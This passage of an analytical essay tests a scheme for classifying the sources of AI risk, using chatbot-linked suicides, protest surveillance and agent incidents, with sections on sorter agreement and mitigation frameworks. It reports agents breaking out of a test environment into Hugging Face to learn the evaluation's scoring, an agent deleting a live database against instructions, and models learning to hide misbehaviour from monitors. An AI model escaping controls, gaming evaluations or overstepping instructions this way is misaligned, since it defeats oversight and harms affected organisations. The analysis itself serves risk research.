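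OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer to the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Some of the 1,275 mentions were presumably these referrals, so we can't learn much about the conversations from either count alone.

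In a passage quoted by Futurism, the company also attributed the harm at least partly to the boy's "misuse" and "unintended use" of ChatGPT. Misuse in this legal sense means breaking the terms of service. It has little to do with malicious use, because a boy in distress who breaks them is not trying to harm, deceive or coerce anyone. According to Carrier Management (2025), the family's lawyer replied that the boy had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

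If the lawyer is right, the system worked as specified, and the main source is psychological. If OpenAI's own rules barred the replies that the family describes, it did not, and the main source is the model. The family blames OpenAI more heavily by arguing that it made a deliberate choice, which is worse than a fault, but that argument also moves the case out of the model class. The class therefore can't be used to decide who is to blame. The record will list the same two sources in either case, and only their order will change.

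Users can also be harmed by believing what a chatbot tells them without being very attached to it. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the father's suit that October, alleges negligence. If the allegation is correct, the answer on trust would be "yes" here too. Making the chatbot less warm might have weakened an attachment, but it would not necessarily have made the boy doubt what it told him.

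*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reports from court records that, by 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The most substantial ruling came in May 2025, in a mother's suit against the company behind Character.AI, a companion app that her 14-year-old son had used. The judge let most of the claims proceed, treating the app as a product where they concerned defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. In Minai's terms, a missing age check is a model source, while a harmful attachment to a character comes largely through what the character says. The parties settled, and the suit ended in October 2026 without a decision on whether the claims were true.

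### Lawful face recognition turned to repression

Suppose a city installs cameras with face recognition to find missing children and people wanted for violent crimes. The law permits this, and the system works well. Three years later, a new government adds the organisers of peaceful protests to the watchlist. It changes the law first, so the new use is legal too. The police question the organisers' employers, and people stop attending protests.

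People will disagree about whether such a purpose is inappropriate, as discussed in the section on malicious use. If the sorter answers "no", the case is an application risk, because the answers on aim, specification and trust are also "no". The plan depends on coercion, but so does arresting a murderer, so the sorter has to decide whether the coercion is justified. National law is a poor guide when the government has just rewritten it. International human rights law provides an outside standard, since it protects peaceful assembly and allows restrictions only where they are necessary. By that standard, the main source is malicious use. The original cameras are a contributing application source, because the government could not have tracked so many people without them.

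The record should list the search for wanted people and the tracking of organisers as separate risks, even though both use the same cameras. If it has only one entry, written when the city bought the system, nothing will prompt anyone to reconsider the risk's class after the purpose changes. False matches also need their own entry. If the system checks a million faces a day and wrongly matches one in 100,000, it will produce ten false matches a day. This is a model risk if the supplier promised fewer. Reducing the errors would help those ten people, but not an organiser whom the system had identified correctly.

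### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Nobody intended the break-in, which is also discussed in the section on malicious use, so the answer to the question about purpose is "no", even though Chin classes cyber offence as an intentional risk.

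The answer on aim depends on what the agents were trying to do. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. One could argue that OpenAI gave them this aim indirectly, since it told them to succeed at the test and knowing the scoring would help. On this view, the agents chose a bad means to an end they were given, so the answer on aim is "no". The case would then be a model risk because the controls failed to contain the agents.

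An agent that avoids a shutdown is a clear case of an essential risk, even though it is choosing a bad means to a given end. OpenAI's agents likewise adopted intermediate aims that nobody had given them, to leave the test environment and find out how the scoring worked, and they got round controls to pursue them. The answer to the question about aim is therefore "yes", and the main source is essential. The weak controls are a contributing model source, and so is the training if it taught the agents to value a high score above staying within bounds.

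Qiao and colleagues contrast this incident with others that Anthropic disclosed in the same month. In Anthropic's evaluations, people had misconfigured the test environments, which allowed models to reach and affect outside systems. If those models were only carrying out their assigned tasks on whatever computers they could reach, there is no need to assume they had aims of their own, and the incidents are model risks. Disobeying an instruction does not prove that a model has such an aim either. Qiao and colleagues also describe an agent on a coding platform that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The agent may just have failed to follow the instruction. The platform responded by separating development databases from live ones, which is a sensible fix for a model risk.

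Researchers can test whether the gap was the main source of the risk by closing it and repeating the evaluation. Suppose they run it 100 times in a correctly configured environment. If the agents stay inside almost every time, the gap was probably the main source. If they look for another way out in half the runs, closing the gap has blocked one route but left the source in place. Agents that recognise the test might behave better than usual, so a good result would be less conclusive than a bad one.

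Even a bad result would not settle whether the aim comes from the nature of AI. If OpenAI changed its training and the agents then stopped looking for ways out, the behaviour would look much more like a model risk. Classifying the risk as essential is therefore provisional, but it is the safer starting point because a team that records only a model risk may stop investigating once it has repaired the controls.

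### How the order changes the result

Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials. Qiao and colleagues report that the attackers try to win the target's trust and then gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money. How this fraud is classed depends on which question the sorter asks first. It is malicious use if the sorter starts with purpose, because the criminals' purpose is illicit, but a psychological risk if the sorter starts with trust, because the fraud works only when the victim trusts the voice.

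Four questions can be asked in 24 orders. Voice-clone fraud gets a "yes" only on purpose and trust, so its class depends on which of those two is asked first. Purpose comes before trust in 12 of the 24 orders. If a thief exploits a missing access check in a bank's chatbot to send customers false payment instructions, and the customers trust them, the answers on purpose, specification and trust are all "yes". Each of the three classes is then the result in 8 of the 24 orders.

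The table shows how the sorter would classify the worked cases if the questions came in reverse order: trust, specification, aim, then purpose.

| Case | Questions answered "yes" | Main source in the original order | Main source in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | Purpose, trust | Malicious use | Psychological |
| The Belgian man's death | Trust | Psychological | Psychological |
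| Adam Raine's death, if OpenAI's rules barred the alleged replies | Specification, trust | Model | Psychological |
| Face recognition used against protesters | Purpose | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Aim, specification | Essential | Model |

The questions are in their original order because, when a "yes" to one nearly always means a "yes" to another, the narrower question should come first. A system that pursues an aim nobody gave it has almost always departed from its specification, so asking about specification before aim would leave the essential class nearly empty. Almost every deception relies on somebody's trust, so asking about trust before purpose would move most fraud into the psychological class. Asking about specification before trust leaves the psychological class with the harms that occur when a system works properly, which no other class describes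 well.

That reasoning does not make the order correct for every purpose. A bank's training department might reasonably ask about trust first, because it cannot arrest criminals but can teach staff to ring back on a known number. Organisations that want to compare their figures need to agree on one order. Otherwise, one bank could count identical frauds as malicious use and another as psychological risk.

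The order also has a drawback, because it makes application risk the class for whatever is left over, although Minai gives it its own definition. Lost clerical jobs belong there, but many structural risks end up there too, such as the risk that two sound AI military advisers lead both their governments into war. The application class may grow only because the questions fail to identify some other source of risk.

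### One main source and all the contributing ones

An incident record should list one main source and every contributing source. Qiao and colleagues treat harms similarly, observing that a single incident often involves several areas of risk and using the primary impact to tell overlapping areas apart. The OECD's monitor allows several harm labels per incident but does not rank them.

Unranked labels make totals harder to read. Suppose 100 incidents carry 160 source labels, 40 of which are psychological. Psychological sources then account for 25% of the labels (40 ÷ 160) but appear in 40% of the incidents (40 ÷ 100), and readers may quote either figure as "the share of psychological risk". With one main source per incident, the shares add up to 100%. But recording only the main source is worse, because the Belgian case would be filed as psychological and an engineer searching the model class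 for dangerous training methods would not find it.

The fuller record adds 20 minutes per incident if a sorter needs 5 minutes to check each of the four remaining classes. For the roughly 4,600 records that the OECD's monitor collected for 2025, this comes to more than 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year. The estimate is probably low for serious cases, because finding out whether a harm would have happened without a particular safeguard can require an investigation.

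Listing several sources may also blur responsibility. A company can blame the user's dependence, a hospital can blame the company's model, and a regulator can blame both. OpenAI argued in its filing in the Raine case that the boy's own conduct caused the harm "in whole or in part", and an official record listing psychological dependence as a source could help a defendant make that argument. Naming a single source would at least give one party a clear duty to act.

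Naming one party would often give false clarity, because that party may control only part of what went wrong. It is better to write beside each source who could have changed it. In the Belgian case, this would make responsibility clearer by showing that one party, Chai, controlled both the engagement training and the emotional style that Pierre became attached to.

The extra work is harder to justify for small incidents. A database's maintainers could record only the main source when a chatbot gives a wrong refund, and list every source for deaths, large losses and agents that escape their controls. They would have to review that choice from time to time, because a contributing source that seems trivial in one refund may recur in thousands.

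## Checking the result: shared causes and agreement between sorters

When a harm happens only if two things go wrong together, neither does more of the damage than the other. The four questions still always produce a main source, which can make it seem that this source did most of the damage. Epidemiologists face the same problem because most diseases have several causes, and in 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a simple model for it.

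### Rothman's component causes

In Rothman's model, a *sufficient cause* is a set of conditions that together produce an effect and would not produce it if any one were missing. Each condition in the set is a *component cause*. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives Rothman's example of cholera. Drinking contaminated water causes the disease only if certain other factors are all present too. Epidemiologists often draw a sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices.

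The same effect can result from different combinations of causes. According to *Educational note*, smoking and oral contraceptives may both contribute to a younger woman's heart attack, while an older man's may have quite different causes.

Suppose a housing office uses a program to score applicants, and an eligible family loses a home only if its score is biased and a clerk accepts the score unchecked. The program gives a biased score with probability 0.2, and the clerk independently accepts a score unchecked with probability 0.5. The probability of harm is

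0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

so 100 of every 1,000 cases end in harm. If the office removes the bias, it prevents all 100. If it gets clerks to check every score, and they always spot the bias, it also prevents all 100. Each source therefore accounts for 100% of the harm, and the shares add up to 200%. *The causal pie model* repeats Rothman's similar example of a light at home, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. Each is fully responsible for the light, so the total is 500%.

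The biased score is a model risk and the clerk's misplaced trust is a psychological one, but nobody can say how much of the harm each one caused. Splitting the harm equally would suggest that fixing the program saves 50 families, when it would save 100. This holds even if the two probabilities aren't independent. If clerks shared the program's bias and accepted 70% of its biased scores, 140 families would lose a home, and removing either source would still save them all.

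Partial improvements do not add up either. Halving the number of biased scores prevents 50 harms, and so does halving the number of unchecked ones. Doing both leaves

0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

or 25 harms in 1,000 cases, so the two improvements together prevent 75 harms, not 100.

Suppose another 50 families lose a home because the clerk fails to notice an out-of-date address. Removing the bias would prevent 100 of the 150 harms (67%), while checking every application would prevent all 150 (100%). *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a method that makes the shares add up to 100% by assigning them to whole pies. Here, the biased score and the missing check would together receive 67%, and the out-of-date address and the missing check would together receive 33%. The method still doesn't divide the harm between the program and the clerk.

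Small shares are also easy to misread. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes reports that attributed about 25% of breast cancer to the major known risk factors, which some people took to mean that the other 75% had no known cause. In Rothman's model, the shares due to known and unknown factors can add up to more than 100%, because a single case may have needed both. Similarly, if better training would have prevented a quarter of AI incidents, other measures might still have prevented more than three quarters.

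### Choosing which source to remove

Someone who wants to prevent a harm with several necessary sources should remove the one that is cheaper or surer to remove, even if it is not the main source. Suppose the housing office handles 1,000 cases a year, and in 100 of them a clerk would accept a biased score and cause harm. Retraining the program costs €60,000 once and removes 70% of the biased scores. Extra checks cost €30,000 a year and catch 90% of the biased scores that clerks would otherwise have accepted. In the first year, retraining costs about €857 per harm prevented, and the checks cost about €333. Over three years, retraining costs about €286 per harm prevented, while the checks still cost about €333.

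The checks may also become less thorough as clerks come to trust the program. But only the checks would catch the out-of-date addresses. Once the office has completely removed one source, removing the other prevents more of these harms only if the first measure fails.

The choice is harder when two complete pies are present in the same case. Suppose a family has both a biased score and an out-of-date address, and either alone would have led the clerk to refuse the family. Removing only one of them would not have saved the home. The test for a contributing source is whether the harm would have happened without it, so the test would miss both. A sorter who suspects such a case should also check what would have happened without either.

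*Unraveling Causality* explains that counterfactual reasoning is used to answer "what if?" and Rothman's model to answer "why does it happen?" A sorter can use the model to show that the bias and the address each belonged to a complete pie, meaning a set of conditions that together produce the outcome. But the sorter has to know which conditions were present, and a short news report may not mention them.

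### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

When a harm has several sources, two careful people may classify it differently. One may call the family's case a model risk because the score was biased, while the other calls it a psychological risk because the clerk trusted the score. Asking the questions in a fixed order should reduce such disagreements. Researchers can test this by having two people sort the same incidents separately and comparing the results.

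The percentage of matching answers is misleading because even people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into Minai's four operational classes. Both use the classes 40, 30, 20 and 10 times, and they agree on 70 incidents. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on a share of

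0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

so kappa is

(0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.57

The sorters' agreement is 57% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a value of 0.57. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

A high kappa does not show that either person is right, because both may have misunderstood a definition in the same way. It also does not show where they disagree. If most of the 30 disagreements are between the model and psychological classes, one clearer definition might resolve them. Comparing totals would not reveal the problem, because both people used each class the same number of times and their charts would be identical.

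Kappa also depends on how common each class is. Suppose both people put 85 incidents in one class and 5 in each of the others, and again agree on 70. Chance agreement is now 0.73, so kappa is about −0.11. Real labels can be even more uneven. In the AI Incident Database, 958 of the 988 incidents with machine-made labels have the risk placed after the system's release. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree about 94% of the time.

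Small samples make kappa imprecise. In the first example, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.44 to 0.70. With the same rate of agreement on only 10 incidents, the range would be roughly 0.2 to 1.

### Agreement on real AI incidents

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built a large collection of AI incidents from news reports and had experts label 2,285 of them. A language model proposed the labels, two experts independently reviewed each incident, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.74.

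This result is encouraging, but the single figure covers labels for causes, risk levels and subject areas together, so agreement on causes alone may have been higher or lower. The experts may also have agreed partly because they started from the same proposed labels.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models on the experts' labels. The model they used for the full collection matched the final labels on whether a human or an AI caused the incident in 80% of test cases, and on whether the harm was intentional in 78%. It matched them on timing in 94%, but its F1 score for timing was only 0.34 out of 1. That score appears to give rare labels as much weight as common ones, so the model probably reached 94% mainly by choosing the most common label.

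The AI Incident Database's causal labels also come from a language model. The tool behind them, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), summarises the reports on each incident, classifies its risks and then rates the severity of the harm. Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Mylius therefore advises readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative.

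MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two expert reviewers and eight models classified 10 incidents from the database. Agreement between the reviewers, measured with a version of kappa that penalises near misses less than large disagreements, was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. For causes, every model agreed with the reviewers' final labels more often than the reviewers had agreed with each other. But the reviewers had discussed their disagreements before settling on the final labels, which probably removed some of their mistakes and made the labels easier for the models to match.

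At first, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers on EU risk levels less often than chance would predict. After MIT clarified the instructions, the best model reached the human level of agreement. But this test used the same 10 incidents that had guided the changes, so the model may do worse on new ones.

Two other studies compared how well people agreed with each other and with a model. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) sorted the responses to incidents, such as lawsuits and product withdrawals, rather than their causes. Two people labelled 300 records without seeing each other's answers or the model's. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and a model agreed on which incidents matched a precise description. The table gives average kappas where there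 were several pairs.

| Study and task | People | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popchanovska and colleagues, responses to incidents | 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Mengesha and colleagues, self-driving vehicle injuries | 3 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues, chatbots | 4 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In every row, the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, but it was not necessarily more accurate. If its labels tend to fall between two people's labels, it will be closer to each of them than they are to each other. Mengesha and colleagues call their own comparison a sanity check because they had so few people. One person agreed with the model perfectly, and the researchers suspect this person may have seen its labels.

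The records that Popchanovska and colleagues used could have up to five labels each, and the two people labeling them chose exactly the same set for only 27% of the records, despite a kappa of 0.76. If an incident record lists contributing sources, sorters might likewise usually agree on the main source but rarely on the whole list.

Models can also agree closely with each other. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), two Claude models labelled 1,901 incidents, and the kappa between them was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk. The larger model's kappa against one person was 0.92, on 100 incidents. The comparison with a person is stronger evidence because both models come from Anthropic and may share some mistakes.

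### Why causes can be harder to agree on

Agreement may be lower when sorters have to decide how a system failed. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people labelled 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement on the type of failure was below 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, so the researchers treated findings that depended on those labels as provisional.

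Good instructions and a narrower task can help sorters agree. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a rulebook to sort 156 failures of AI services into four root causes, including infrastructure faults and wrong model settings. When the researchers labelled 31 of the failures again, kappa was 0.89. But all four causes would belong to Minai's model class, so the engineers never had to choose between a technical fault and a user's misplaced trust.

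Overlapping categories can cause disagreement even when the sorters know the facts. Two researchers who labelled incidents for *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) had an average alpha of 0.94, but only 0.43 for the recruitment category. One had put dismissals decided by AI under recruitment, and the other under supervision.

Rao and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared GPT-4o's labels with the human labels in MIT's AI Risk Repository. The labels matched in 83% of cases, and many of the mismatches were not clearly errors. One entry describes an ideal system that someone uses for a purpose its creators did not intend. The repository lists it under system failures, while GPT-4o labelled it malicious use. In Minai's scheme, it could also be an application risk if the deploying organisation intended that use.

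### Testing Minai's classes

Nobody appears to have tested whether people agree when they sort incidents into Minai's classes. The existing studies cannot replace such a test because none of them asked sorters to separate model, application and psychological risks, or to judge whether a purpose was "inappropriate".

Researchers could give 200 incident reports to two pairs of people who had not helped write the procedure. One pair would use only Minai's definitions and the other would use the four questions, and neither would see a model's suggestions. A higher kappa for the second pair would suggest that the questions help, although researchers would need several pairs to rule out differences between the people. They should also report agreement on each question. Agreement might be lowest on the question about specification, because news reports seldom describe what a developer had promised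 a system would do or instructed it to do.

A rule for missing facts could make the answers more consistent. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) assumed the worst when reports did not say whether harm had occurred, as with a chatbot that had convinced a user to have a dog put down. Such a rule can raise kappa without making the labels more accurate, since everyone who follows it will make the same guess, even when it is wrong.

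The test could also improve the definitions. For *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) collected more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents over nine rounds and revised their definitions where people disagreed. Anyone who revised the definitions of Minai's classes this way would need new incidents for the final test, because the revised definitions would already fit the old ones.

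Two people cannot realistically sort every incident in a database of thousands. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models independently sort 6,639 incidents and treated disagreement between them as a sign that a case was ambiguous. People could review the ambiguous cases. They should also review a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, because otherwise nobody would notice a mistake that all the models make.

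## Does each class need its own measures?

Agreement on a risk's class matters only if the class helps someone decide what to do, and Minai thinks it does. He recommends careful data curation, testing and documentation for model risks; policy and regulation for application risks; and law enforcement, global rules and defensive AI for malicious use. He sees no clear remedy for psychological risks.

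This is a sensible starting point, but several cases do not fit it. Ten banks that depend on one provider face a model risk by Minai's own classification, but they need a second supplier, because data curation will not keep them running during an outage. Training a model to refuse a swindler's requests defends against malicious use, but developers do this, not the police. Developers can also make a chatbot less warm, and some governments have passed laws on companion chatbots, so even the psychological class has partial remedies.

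Minai argues that risks with different sources need different measures. That works for measures that act on the source, but others act later, on the event or the harm. Suppose a bank holds every unusual transfer for a day and calls the customer on a known number. The delay can stop a payment that a criminal obtained with a cloned voice, a payment to an account number that a chatbot invented, and a payment that an AI agent attempted for an aim of its own. The bank doesn't need to know which kind it is facing. Preventing them at the source would require policing for the first, better training data for the second, and research on misalignment for the third.

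Minai's rationale is therefore strongest where people can act early. Google DeepMind and China's cybersecurity standards committee have both built frameworks that link groups of risks to groups of measures in enough detail to test the idea.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind group risks by the measures they share rather than by source. They consider harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and they plan for AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

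| Area | What happens | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI cause harm, against the developer's intent | Training the model to refuse, monitoring, restricting access, protecting the model from theft |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Better oversight during training, monitoring, access control |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | More capable AI, avoiding extreme stakes, automatic checks on the AI's actions, staged deployment |
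| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one of them would not have prevented the harm | New norms and institutions |

The areas differ mainly in whether there is an adversary and who it is. A hacker who uses AI to attack a power grid is an adversary, unlike an agent that burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

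This difference affects how good a safeguard has to be. Suppose a safeguard fails on one harmful request in a thousand. Someone who makes a single such request by accident has a 0.1% chance of getting through. An attacker who tries 1,000 versions, each with the same independent chance, gets through at least once with probability

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

A failure rate that is acceptable for accidents can be too high to protect against an attacker. Shah and colleagues therefore trust ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes but want stricter tests against misuse. They would give the red team, the people who try to break the safeguards, extra advantages such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the team does.

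So far this supports Minai, since the source of the risk determines what counts as an adequate test. But monitoring and access control appear under both misuse and misalignment, and many of the tools could be the same. Against misuse, a developer might use a program that estimates how likely each exchange is to be harmful, and offer the most dangerous capabilities only to vetted users. Against misalignment, the developer treats the AI as a possibly untrustworthy insider, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access.

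The developer still has to use the monitor differently for a misbehaving model than for hackers. If the developer trains the model on the monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor out of training. A team that installed the monitor only to catch hackers might overlook this precaution.

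Shah and colleagues call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of its own parameters, which combines misalignment with misuse. They expect developers can mostly combine the measures for both areas, but say future work should look for measures specific to such combinations. This is a more modest claim than Minai's, because developers use an area only to choose which list of measures to consult, and they can consult two lists.

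Structural risks do not fit the paper's own rule of grouping risks by the measures that address them. Shah and colleagues say that each of these risks often needs a bespoke approach, so shared measures cannot define the area. These risks are alike in that one developer acting alone can do little about them, which is why the paper leaves them out of its detailed plans. It also leaves out mistakes, because severe harm from them seems much less likely. The paper therefore works out grouping by measures in detail for only two of its four areas, and those two share some of their most important measures.

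### China's three classes

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the first version of the country's *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. The framework separated inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, from application risks, which come from its use. In 2025 the committee added a class for wider effects on society and began to grade risks by seriousness, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

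The committee released the third version on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. The framework is not legally binding, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to judge companies against it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes and gives each its own section of technical safeguards. This looks like strong support for Minai, but its classes differ from his. The application class combines careless, excessive and malicious use, and includes emotional dependence on humanlike robots, which Minai would call a psychological risk. The third class, secondary risks, covers effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, as well as the possibility that AI escapes human control.

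However, most of the framework's advice is not arranged by class. In the Chinese text, the safeguards for the three classes take up about six pages, with about one page on secondary risks. About 14 more pages contain governance measures for all risks and separate guidelines for the people who develop models, build applications, run them and use them. Another nine pages are an appendix on managing the risks of one technology, AI agents. Page counts are a crude guide to importance, but they suggest that the committee found class useful for organising only part of its advice.

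The committee also lists similar behaviour in more than one class. Under inherent risks, it describes models that exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores and broke into real systems outside it. Under application risks, it describes agents that launch cyberattacks of their own accord while pursuing a legitimate task, and again mentions models that broke out of test environments. It warns that such behaviour can turn into real attacks when developers do too little to constrain the model, isolate the test environment and monitor it in real time. Better isolation would reduce the risk in both classes, which is why the measure appears more than once.

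In other cases, a single class needs very different measures. TC260's class of inherent risks includes both invented facts and the danger that other countries will use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software. A developer can reduce the first risk by training the model, but not the second. Minai's model class has the same weakness, since it includes both biased data and dependence on one provider.

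Some measures also apply to more than one class. SESEC's summary of the first version lists content identification as a measure for inherent risks, but identifying AI-generated content also helps against forgers. In the third version, the committee promotes it, along with testing and traceability, as a tool for AI risks in general, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio.

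Chinese officials put at least as much weight on matching measures to the level of risk. TC260 grades risks by the setting in which a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used, and matches measures to the grade. Suppose a photo app and a hospital use the same image model with the same flaw. Under Minai's scheme, both would get the same kinds of measure because the source of the risk is the same. The scheme would not show that the hospital should spend far more on testing.

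### Measures that serve several classes

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), by Saeri and colleagues at MIT, sorts 831 measures from 13 documents into four groups: governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. The groups contain 23 smaller categories, including data governance, staged deployment, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

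None of the four groups matches one of Minai's classes. This is weak evidence against him, because the researchers set out to describe kinds of activity and could have sorted the same measures by the risk each one addresses. Trying to assign individual categories to his classes is more informative. Data governance belongs mostly with model risks, as Minai would expect. The table shows why three other categories are harder to place.

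| Measure | Model risk | Application risk | Malicious-use risk | Psychological risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Several hospitals receive the same wrong dose from a chatbot | Taxis from different fleets crash at dusk | Several banks hear the same cloned voice | Several families describe the same dependence on a companion |
| Staged deployment | Errors appear in a dialect the developer had not tested | The first firms to use a program stop training beginners | Security teams repair flaws before attackers get the model | Early users grow more attached while enjoying the chatbot less |
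| Monitoring after release | Wrong answers become more common after an update | A tool for drafting letters starts deciding claims | One account requests thousands of fake notices | A user talks through the night for weeks |

All three measures can serve all four classes, but people have to look for something different in each. A team that monitors only for attackers might see a user who talks all night as a loyal customer and miss a possible psychological risk. The classes are useful here as a checklist for designing a shared measure, though Minai gives them a different role.

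A shared measure may also work much better for one class than for another. Suppose a developer first releases a chatbot to 1,000 people. If it gives one user in ten a wrong answer, the developer will almost certainly find out. If it seriously harms one user in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.10

The first stage would need about 30,000 people to raise that chance to 95%. Staged deployment is therefore good at revealing common errors but poor at revealing rare psychological harm, unless the stages are large and last long enough for an attachment to form. It can also miss malicious use, because an attacker may not get access until the full release.

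Dividing budgets by class can leave shared measures without funding. Suppose a monitoring team costs €200,000 a year and would prevent €90,000 of harm from each of three classes. If each class has its own manager and budget, each manager compares €90,000 with €200,000 and declines to fund the team. Yet the team would prevent €270,000 of harm in total, a net gain of €70,000. A company that took Minai's rationale literally could easily make this mistake.

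European regulators have not divided the work by source. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models sets out one body of duties for developers whose models pose systemic risk. These developers must identify, assess, reduce and report risks throughout a model's life. This suits a regulator because the same developer has to carry out all of these duties whatever the source of the risk. A list of sources can still help the developer decide what to look for when assessing risks.

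### Measures that reduce one class and raise another

Some measures reduce the risks in one class while increasing those in another. Shah and colleagues list making AI more capable among the main remedies for mistakes, and a more capable agent would be less likely to burn out a transmission line. But greater capability also makes a model more useful to a hacker. Under DeepMind's policy, a model that can cause severe harm if misused needs additional safeguards, so reducing mistakes this way can create more work for the people who deal with misuse. Greater capability may also allow an employer to replace more clerks.

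Minai's contrast between centralised and decentralised AI involves a similar trade-off. In centralised AI, a few organisations control the most capable models and other people use them remotely. In decentralised AI, many people hold models that they can run and change themselves. Compared with decentralisation, centralisation makes it easier to cut off a malicious user, but it increases dependence on a few providers and makes it harder for people who build on their models to inspect them.

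TC260's entry on unreliable safety mechanisms describes problems with both closed and open models. With a closed model, the maker alone designs the safeguards, the rules are opaque, outside audits are difficult, and users cannot adapt the safeguards. With an open model, users can remove or weaken the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. Suppose 1,000 organisations run their own copies of a model with a dangerous flaw, and 95% of them install a repair within a month. That leaves 50 copies with the flaw, and an attacker needs only one. A central provider could repair the flaw for everyone in an afternoon, but it could also introduce a new one just as quickly.

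Decentralisation also has mixed effects on malicious use. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in China's 2025 framework about the abuse of open-source models. Yet Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect, modify and use them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Decentralisation can therefore provide the defensive AI that Minai recommends against malicious use, but it can also equip attackers. Who gains more probably depends on whether defenders can find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, which may differ between a large bank and a small clinic with no security staff.

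Centralisation also does little about malicious use by the people in control. A company can ban a customer who plans a fraud, but there may be nobody inside the company who can stop its owners or a government that gives them orders. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, so a developer's own harmful purposes don't count as misuse. Minai's malicious-use class is better for judging centralisation because it has no such limit and so includes the people who keep their access when everyone else's is restricted.

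The most troubling trade-off concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or Misuse?* that AGI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims if it is misaligned, or by serving people with terrible aims if it is aligned. They think many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the danger of catastrophic misuse.

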